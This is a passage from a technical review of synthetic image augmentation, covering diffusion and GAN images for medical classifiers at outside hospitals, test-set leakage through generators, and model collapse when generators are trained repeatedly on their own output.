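Ktena and colleagues tested diffusion models, not GANs, on tissue samples, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They repeated each experiment five times.

The task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue samples from five hospitals that stain their slides differently. The generator was trained on 302,436 labelled and 1.8 million unlabelled image patches from three of the hospitals. At the hospital held out for the final test, generated images combined with random colour changes raised the classifier's accuracy by 48.5% in relative terms, compared with no augmentation. But the improvement over colour changes alone was only 3.2%, which means that this much simpler method had already raised accuracy by about 44% on a shift that consists largely of stain colour.

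For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on 201,055 images from CheXpert, a Californian dataset, and tested on 17,723 from another dataset, ChestX-ray14. Generated images raised the average AUROC for five conditions by 5.2% in relative terms and shrank the gap between men and women by 44.6%. This is the paper's best evidence of a benefit under shift, because the generator had not trained on any images from the second dataset and all the classifiers took the same number of training steps. But the two datasets differ in patients, equipment and labelling rules, so it's unclear which of these differences the generated images helped with.

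The skin classifier trained on 16,530 cases from the United States. In one test, the researchers limited the less common sex to 100 training images. Generated images then raised sensitivity to three kinds of skin cancer by a relative 27.3% on American patients and 63.5% on 6,639 Australian images. The generator had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source. The result shows that a hospital's unlabelled images can help a classifier adapt to that hospital, but not how well the classifier would do at a hospital that supplied no images.

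Narrowing the gap between patient groups at one hospital may not narrow it at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, from 2024, found that fairness corrections that worked on familiar data did not carry over to shifted data. Researchers therefore need to measure gaps at each new site, as Ktena and colleagues did where the outside data recorded patients' sex.

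### GAN images at outside hospitals

Two recent GAN studies report large gains at other hospitals, but in both the GAN brought in data from outside the classifier's training set.

In *Addressing the Generalizability of AI in Radiology*, Brugnara, Jayachandran Preetha and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect new multiple sclerosis lesions by comparing a patient's successive brain scans. They developed it with scans from 669 patients and tested it on 134 patients at another institution. Adding GAN images raised the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.955 internally and from 0.836 to 0.933 at the other institution. The external gain was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

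*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, presents this as a sign that such augmentation can simulate differences between institutions. But the result could also come from training on scans of additional brains. According to the study's model card, *Attention-based 3D CNN for detection of new MS FLAIR lesions*, the GAN built its synthetic scans from OASIS-3, a separate collection of brain scans. A simpler way of adding lesions to the OASIS-3 scans might therefore have worked as well.

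Simpler methods can work better than GANs for augmenting brain lesion images. In *Self-supervised brain lesion generation for effective data augmentation of medical images*, segmentation networks trained with conditional-GAN augmentation had Dice scores of 51 to 53. Copying lesions from one scan and pasting them into another gave 55, and a related method called CarveMix gave 57. Diffusion models may do better still. *MSRepaint* (2026) uses one to blend artificial lesions into the surrounding tissue, and reports better segmentation than with CarveMix on datasets from outside the training domain.

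Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, ran a much larger test. They trained StyleGAN2 on bone scans of 9,170 patients in Vienna. To represent a small hospital, they then trained a classifier on scans from 181 patients in Brescia, Italy, only 11 of whom had signs of bone metastases. The four outside test sets contained 7,472 scans from Florence, Lisbon, China and a later period in Vienna.

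When trained only on the real Brescia scans, the classifier was barely better than guessing at detecting metastases, with an average AUROC of 0.54 across the internal test and the four external ones. Adding 50 GAN scans per real scan raised this average by 0.33. GAN scans helped less with detecting signs of cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease that 68 of the Brescia patients appeared to have. The AUROC for that task was already at least 0.90 without GAN scans, and the largest average gain was 0.05.

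The gain for metastases is far too large to be chance, but most of it probably comes from what the GAN had learned in Vienna, where 1,055 patients had signs of metastases. Training on GAN scans alone worked about as well as training on real and GAN scans together. The GAN was thus a way to share information from one hospital's scans without sending the scans themselves. Sharing a classifier trained in Vienna might have been a simpler way to do this. Haberl and colleagues used such a classifier to discard GAN scans that didn't match their labels, but they didn't test it at the other hospitals in any of their three training scenarios.

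### Chest X-rays and retinas

The largest tests at other hospitals used diffusion models. In *Synthetically Enhanced*, Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a closed-set generator on 72,053 CheXpert X-rays and added up to ten generated images per real one to the classifier's training set. With ten per real image, the AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.804 on new CheXpert patients. It rose almost as much on X-rays from other hospitals, from 0.749 to 0.770 on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston, and from 0.739 to 0.756 on 270,384 X-rays from Emory University in Georgia.

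These gains are consistent but small compared with the effect of better real data. A classifier trained only on real MIMIC-CXR images scored 0.784 at Emory, while one trained on CheXpert with 720,000 generated images scored 0.756. The MIMIC-CXR training set was about two and a half times as large as the CheXpert set, and it included both of the frontal views in the Emory data, while the CheXpert set had only one.

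*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using generated X-rays. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on web data, to MIMIC-CXR and made 565,154 images. They balanced the images by sex and, as far as they could, across four racial and ethnic groups. The table gives AUROC for classifiers with access to about 66,000 real images, the generated ones, or both. Only the first column of results is from the hospital that supplied the real training images.

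| Training | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
| Generated only | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.753 | 0.635 |
| Real and generated mixed | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Generated first, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

Mixing real and generated images improved results on three of the four outside datasets but not at the original hospital, so testing only at that hospital would have missed the benefit. Training on generated images first and real ones afterwards gave the best result on every dataset. This order may have helped partly by stopping the classifier from relying on the generator's traces, which is why Qraitem and colleagues used it. Longer training may also have helped, since the stage on generated images was added to the usual training on real ones.

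The two-stage method also narrowed the AUROC gap between the best and worst patient groups by an average of 16% on the outside datasets. But on PadChest, the gap between groups defined by sex and age widened from 0.295 to 0.315, even though the classifier improved for every group.

Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*. Their system predicts from a photograph of the retina whether a diabetic patient will develop, within two years, eye disease that needs referral. They trained it on 72,559 eyes from south-east London, of which 1,351 developed the disease, and used a diffusion model to add synthetic positive cases. They then tested it on 9,071 other London eyes and 2,842 from Birmingham.

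| Added positive cases | AUROC, London | AUROC, Birmingham |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 0.756 |
| Real ones repeated once | 0.823 | 0.718 |
| One generated per real one | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| Two generated per real one | 0.851 | 0.717 |
| Four generated per real one | 0.844 | 0.750 |

The abstract gives 0.845 for two generated cases per real one in London, but the results table gives 0.851. Generated images helped in London at every ratio, though only one of the gains was statistically significant (p = 0.044). In Birmingham, the AUROC showed no consistent change. That test had at most 59 positive eyes, and the 95% confidence interval for the system without generated cases ran from 0.680 to 0.831, so the test could easily have missed a benefit as large as London's. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the flagged patients develop the disease, did improve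 in Birmingham.

The two cities' patients also differed in ethnicity. About 28% of the patients in the London training data were Black and 7% were South Asian, compared with 6% and 23% in Birmingham. A generator trained on the London data could have reinforced features typical of London patients' eyes.

Nderitu and colleagues report no calibration results, although adding two generated cases per real one would roughly triple the predicted odds of disease unless something offset it. AUROC would not show this change. The other studies of outside hospitals also rely mainly on AUROC or accuracy. Saba and colleagues tested calibration more carefully, but they used patient records from a single source.

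### What systematic reviews found

Reviews of medical GAN research give some reason to doubt the published successes. *Generative Adversarial Network (Generative Artificial Intelligence) in Pediatric Radiology*, a 2023 review, covers GANs for several tasks, including augmentation. In about 80% of the studies, researchers reported that their GAN outperformed other approaches, by 0.1% to 158.6%. The review also reports small datasets, a lack of external validation and no calculation of the sample size needed. With so little data, chance alone should produce more failures, so researchers may be publishing mainly their successes.

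*Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury Using Transformer-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an example of a published null result. GAN images of heart tissue raised a classifier's AUROC from 0.978 to 0.982, which was not statistically significant, but the high baseline left little room for improvement.

*Enhancing cancer differentiation with synthetic MRI examinations via generative models*, a 2022 review, found that most papers gave too little information to judge or repeat the experiments. *Systematic review of generative adversarial networks (GANs) in cell microscopy* (2025) calls experimental design one of the biggest flaws, because the studies used different datasets, baselines and measures, and many did not share their code. The best results in that review came from combining GAN images with ordinary augmentation, as they did for Bowles and colleagues.

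### When the generator has trained on the test patients

Generated images can leak information about the test set even if the classifier never trains on a real test image. Suppose researchers train a GAN on images from 1,000 patients and only then set 200 of those patients aside for testing. The GAN's images carry information about those 200 patients and their diagnoses. A classifier trained on the generated images benefits from this information, while one trained only on real images from the other 800 patients doesn't, so the GAN may appear to help even if its images don't help classify images from new patients.

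In the worst case, the generator reproduces its training images. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024) shows generated chest X-rays that a radiologist judged to be copies of real ones, with small changes such as missing blood vessels. Altering the images during the generator's training reduced this copying.

*Improving COVID-19 CXR Detection with Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2021) is a clear example of the leak. The researchers used a StyleGAN to improve a COVID-19 classifier's results at a local hospital, but they based the GAN's images on the test data. They acknowledge that this may be a light form of leakage and that resampling the real images might have worked just as well.

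Khosravi and colleagues trained a classifier on real MIMIC-CXR images plus images from a generator trained on CheXpert. The generated images raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.043 on CheXpert patients outside the generator's training data and by 0.070 on patients in that data. The difference of 0.027 is only a rough estimate of the effect, because the second group excluded X-rays with uncertain labels, but it is larger than any gain the same team found from adding generated CheXpert images to real CheXpert images.

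They warn that this leak may have inflated earlier results, and cite the liver study as an example. That seems unfair, at least regarding the GAN's training, since Frid-Adar and colleagues report using the same split for their GANs as for their classifier.

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, describes how to prevent the leak. Researchers should split the patients before training the generator, train it only on the development group, check its images for near-copies, and test the classifier on real patients whose images were not used to train either model. The split has to be by patient rather than by image, especially when three-dimensional scans are cut into slices, because neighbouring slices of one patient look almost the same. In the MRI review, 26 of the studies had cut scans this way.

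The review also recommends testing on real data from other hospitals, because a generator can amplify the marks that one hospital's equipment leaves on images while seeming to add variety. A classifier that relies on those marks could do well on new patients from the same hospital, even when the training and test data are perfectly separated, but fail at another hospital.

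## Training again and again on generated images

The experiments so far involved one round of generation, in which a generator learned from a dataset and a classifier learned from the generator's images. If those images are also used to train the next generator, errors can build up from one generator to the next. Generated images can enter the training data by design, for example when hospitals share generated scans in place of real ones, or by accident, because people post generated images on the web. LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, already contains images made by StyleGAN. Researchers call the decline caused by these accumulating errors model collapse, but they disagree about when it happens and what the term means.

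### StyleGAN2 trained on its own faces

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiments with GANs in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first posted in July 2023. They trained generators in sequence, each from scratch, and compared three kinds of loop. In all three, the first generator learned only from real images.

| Loop | Real images for later generators | Image generators tested | Result without truncation |
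|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | None | GANs and diffusion | Quality and variety fall |
| Synthetic augmentation | The same ones every time | StyleGAN2 and diffusion | Both fall more slowly |
| Fresh data | New ones every time | Diffusion on MNIST | Quality and variety level off |

The researchers measured FID, precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in a network's feature space, and it is low when the generated images are poor. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, and it is low when some kinds of image are missing from the generated set.

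The first StyleGAN2 model was trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and each generation produced 70,000 faces to train the next. In the fully synthetic loop, FID rose while precision and recall fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern, possibly caused by StyleGAN2's design, grew stronger with each generation and was obvious after five.

Truncation kept the faces realistic but made them lose variety faster. With a truncation setting of 0.7, precision rose over the generations, recall fell more steeply than it had without truncation, and FID still got worse. A diffusion model trained on MNIST behaved similarly. Without the equivalent of truncation, its digits were illegible by the tenth generation, even though each generator received the digit to draw as an input. With it, the digits stayed legible but converged towards a single version of each. Neither set would be much use for training a classifier,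 but someone checking images one at a time would notice a problem only with the illegible digits.

In the augmentation loop, each generation of StyleGAN2 trained on all 70,000 photographs and the output of every earlier generation. By the sixth generation, photographs made up a sixth of the 420,000 training images. Quality and variety still declined, but more slowly than without photographs.

Fresh real images did more to stop the decline. In the MNIST experiment, FID settled after a few generations at a level that did not depend on how good the first generator was. Alemohammad and colleagues also simulated this loop with Gaussian distributions and truncated sampling. A modest number of synthetic examples improved the result, but too many made it worse, and stronger truncation lowered the number that could be added before this happened. They did not test a GAN with fresh data.

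### Why the tails go first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses the rare examples in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. The paper proves that if each Gaussian is fitted to samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, even if every estimate is correct on average.

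A simple version shows why. Start with a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, draw 100 values, and estimate the variance from them. Then draw 100 values from a Gaussian with the estimated variance, and repeat. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the mean is known to be 0, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also does.

Each new variance is typically about 14% too high or too low, since √(2/100) ≈ 0.14. These errors multiply from one generation to the next, so they don't average out. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves the variance slightly lower, since 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98. With n values per generation, the median variance after k generations is about e^(−k/n).

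| Generations | Median variance | Values more than 1 from the mean | Values more than 3 from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 32% | 1 in 370 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 27% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 20% | 1 in 8,700 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10% | 1 in 1.4 million |

After 20 generations, the distribution looks much the same, but two thirds of the extreme values are gone. A test on typical examples would barely detect this loss.

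Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 values per generation instead of 100, each row of the table would take 100 times as many generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) likewise concludes that collapse from sampling error alone could be very slow in practice.

StyleGAN2 got worse much faster than the Gaussian would. With 70,000 values per generation, five generations would lower the Gaussian's variance by less than 0.01%. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error that probably matter more for a GAN: the network may be unable to represent the distribution, and training may not find the best fit. GANs also tend to leave out modes. Truncation speeds up the loss of variance. If each generation samples with 70% of the fitted variance, five generations cut the variance to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its original value, even without sampling error.

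A rare kind of image can also disappear in a single round of training. If it makes up one in 1,000 images and the next generator trains on 1,000 images, the training set has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A generator trained only on that set would have no examples of this kind to learn from.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model repeatedly on its own text. Performance dropped clearly when later generations trained on none of the original text, but only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of it. The runs that included original text also used twice as many epochs, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

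### Whether keeping the real data is enough

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that most earlier experiments threw away old data at every generation, whereas the web keeps it. They compare replacing the data with accumulating it, meaning that each model trains on the real data plus the output of all earlier models. For linear regression with d inputs, T examples per generation and label noise σ², the error of the nth model is

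$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times that of the first model under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation. Under accumulation it never exceeds about 1.64 times, because generation i adds only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise adds only 1/i² of the first model's squared error. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the error rises slowly but without limit, so a larger training set alone is not enough to bound the error.

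Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. Let p be the synthetic share of N training examples and c² the size of the disagreement between the synthetic labels and the true ones. When N is much larger than d,

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p^2c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They call this strong model collapse, and according to their abstract, one synthetic example in 1,000 can be enough to cause it.

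That is correct in the limit, but approaching the limit can take a very large number of examples per input. If σ² = c² = 1 and the synthetic share is one half, the second term is 0.25, and the first term equals it at four examples per input. If the share is instead one in 1,000, the second term is 0.000001, and the two terms are equal only at a million examples per input, so the effect would never be visible in a small dataset.

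The two results are compatible because the studies increase different quantities. Gerstgrasser and colleagues add generations while keeping the amount of data per generation fixed, and each generation's error is fresh random noise that tends to average out. Dohmatob and colleagues enlarge a single mixture whose synthetic examples all follow the same wrong rule, so extra examples only repeat the mistake.

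A GAN makes both kinds of error. Leaving out a mode is a systematic error, and an invented example shows its effect when training is repeated on generated images. Suppose every generator produces an unusual viewpoint 10% less often than it appears in its training images. The table gives the viewpoint's frequency in the training set, relative to its frequency in the real photographs.

| Training set | Second generation | Sixth | Hundredth |
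|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generator's images only | 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| Real photographs and all earlier generated images | 95% | 86% | 66% |
| Half real photographs, half from the latest generator | 95% | 91% | 91% |

When the errors are systematic, accumulating images slows the loss but doesn't stop it, because the real images become an ever smaller share of the training set. Holding their share at one half stops the loss.

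The image experiments fit this example fairly well. StyleGAN2 kept getting worse in Alemohammad and colleagues' augmentation loop, which accumulated data, although six generations are too few to tell whether it would have levelled off. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained VAEs on celebrity faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. In their language models, error stayed level or fell.

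Part of the dispute is over what counts as avoiding collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded, even if it ends up 64% higher than at the start. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) would call that "mitigation", and reserves "prevention" for loops in which later generations do at least as well as the first. The stricter standard seems right for a classifier that has to recognise people with glasses.

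### The dispute since 2025

Later work has narrowed the disagreement. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that replacing all real data leads to collapse in three more settings, none of which involved images. It also tested a compromise in which data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample, as might happen when computing power is limited, and found that performance declined slowly.

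*When Models Don't Collapse*, also from 2025, proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if the model meets some standard statistical assumptions. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even if the original data stay in the training set. The proof is for models trained by maximum likelihood, so it does not guarantee the same for GANs, which are trained differently.

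There is still no general rule for a safe number of generated images. In Alemohammad and colleagues' simulations with fresh real data, small amounts of synthetic data helped and large amounts hurt. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) kept the real data fixed and found that adding synthetic data hurt at first but helped beyond a threshold.

Collapsing models can also shift from producing new images to copying their training images. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found this shift in diffusion models trained recursively on CIFAR-10 and on faces. The paper proposes selecting more varied images for each new training set, which reduces the copying.

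By August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still described collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and recovery afterwards as nearly impossible. This is the least disputed part of the subject. Researchers have not settled how much repeated training degrades models when some real data remain, and the answer depends on whether they look at the average or at rare cases.

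### Classifiers trained on contaminated data

In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (November 2022), Hataya, Bao and Arai simulated what might happen if generated images slipped into a dataset like ImageNet. They replaced 20%, 40%, 80% or all of the photographs with Stable Diffusion images made from simple prompts such as "A photo of African elephant". As a control, they replaced the same shares with photographs from WebVision, which its makers collected by searching the web for the class names.

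They also trained a new diffusion model on each contaminated set, completing one round of training a generator on generated images. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, followed by the new diffusion model's scores.

| Share replaced | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion images (%) | Accuracy, WebVision photographs (%) | New generator's FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
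| 0% | 75.7 | 75.7 | 14.9 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| 20% | 74.5 | 75.1 | 12.6 | 0.699 | 0.621 |
| 40% | 72.6 | 73.9 | 11.0 | 0.730 | 0.585 |
| 80% | 65.3 | 68.3 | 12.5 | 0.795 | 0.490 |
| 100% | 15.7 | 61.3 | 16.9 | 0.831 | 0.364 |

The classifier lost little accuracy when up to 40% of the ImageNet photographs were replaced with synthetic images. At 80% it lost 10.4 points, but replacing the same share with real photographs from another source lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, so most of the loss came from removing the original photographs rather than from using synthetic ones. The effects of the two kinds of replacement differed greatly only when no ImageNet photographs remained. The two other classifiers, a transformer and a newer convolutional network, showed the same pattern with Stable Diffusion images.

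The generator's scores are more worrying. At 40% contamination, its FID had improved from 14.9 to 11.0, but its recall had fallen from 0.644 to 0.585, so FID again did not reflect the loss of variety.

Hataya and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety also explains the classifiers' loss of accuracy. The Stable Diffusion images had a recall, a measure of variety, of 0.344, against 0.791 for ImageNet's training photographs. More elaborate prompts raised it to only 0.450 and barely improved the classifier. Some class names were also ambiguous. "Titi" is a monkey in ImageNet but can also be a name for people, plants and places, and the generator produced a mixture of these.

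This was a single round with a web-trained diffusion model, and the classifiers were tested only on ordinary images. None of the work on loops described here tracked a classifier's robustness, rare-class accuracy or calibration from one generation to the next. Alemohammad and colleagues list the effect on classification as a question for future research.

The closest evidence on rare classes is about the generator rather than a classifier trained on its images. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained flow models on Fashion-MNIST for six rounds, mixing fresh real images with the previous model's output and treating bags as the rare class. (The "calibration" in the title refers to fitting their forecasting method, not to a classifier's confidence.) After six rounds, a fixed classifier still labelled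 more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

The researchers added noise to some generated examples before reusing them. The noise pushed images of other clothes over the boundary into the bag class and scattered the typical bags. The training sets had only 128 examples, so we can infer little about the size of the effect in larger sets. But the result does show that counting the images in each class is a poor check, because the count can stay the same when many of the images no longer show what the class is supposed to contain.

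A loop might also strengthen the effects on confidence described earlier. Repeated truncation could make a classifier overconfident, and illegible digits could make it less confident. None of these studies tested either prediction.

### What applies to a single round of GAN images

When someone trains one GAN on real images and adds its output to those images, the GAN's errors reach the classifier once, and no later generator learns from them. Model collapse is therefore no reason to expect a single round to fail. In Zheng and colleagues' study, classifiers improved even when diffusion images made up 95% of the training set. However, a good result from one round doesn't show that the next would be safe.

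The loss of tails does apply, because it begins with the first generator, and this is a good reason to keep every real image.

Dohmatob and colleagues' result also applies to a single round, since their mixture involves no repetition. It matters most to someone who keeps collecting real images and adds generated ones in proportion. If the generator's mistakes stay the same, collecting more real images will eventually stop helping. In their experiments on MNIST with small networks, the damage disappeared only as the synthetic share approached zero. Repeatedly relabelling the synthetic data with a model trained on the mixture restored the benefit of more data, but using the real data alone worked better.

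One round of training on generated images can lead to more rounds without anyone intending it. If the Brescia hospital in the bone-scan study had trained its own GAN on the scans generated in Vienna and sent the resulting images to a third hospital, that hospital would have received second-generation images. For medical generators trained on shared synthetic images, Alemohammad and colleagues recommend checking that the images are varied and free of artifacts, and including as much real data as possible in the training set, preferably new data.

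Recording which images are synthetic also lets researchers leave them out when training the next generator. Watermarks could label the images automatically, but Hataya and colleagues found that some image-generation software lets users switch them off. A watermark is also a hidden artifact, and Alemohammad and colleagues warn that repeated training could amplify it, as it did the cross-hatching in StyleGAN2's images. A list of synthetic images kept with the dataset avoids that problem.
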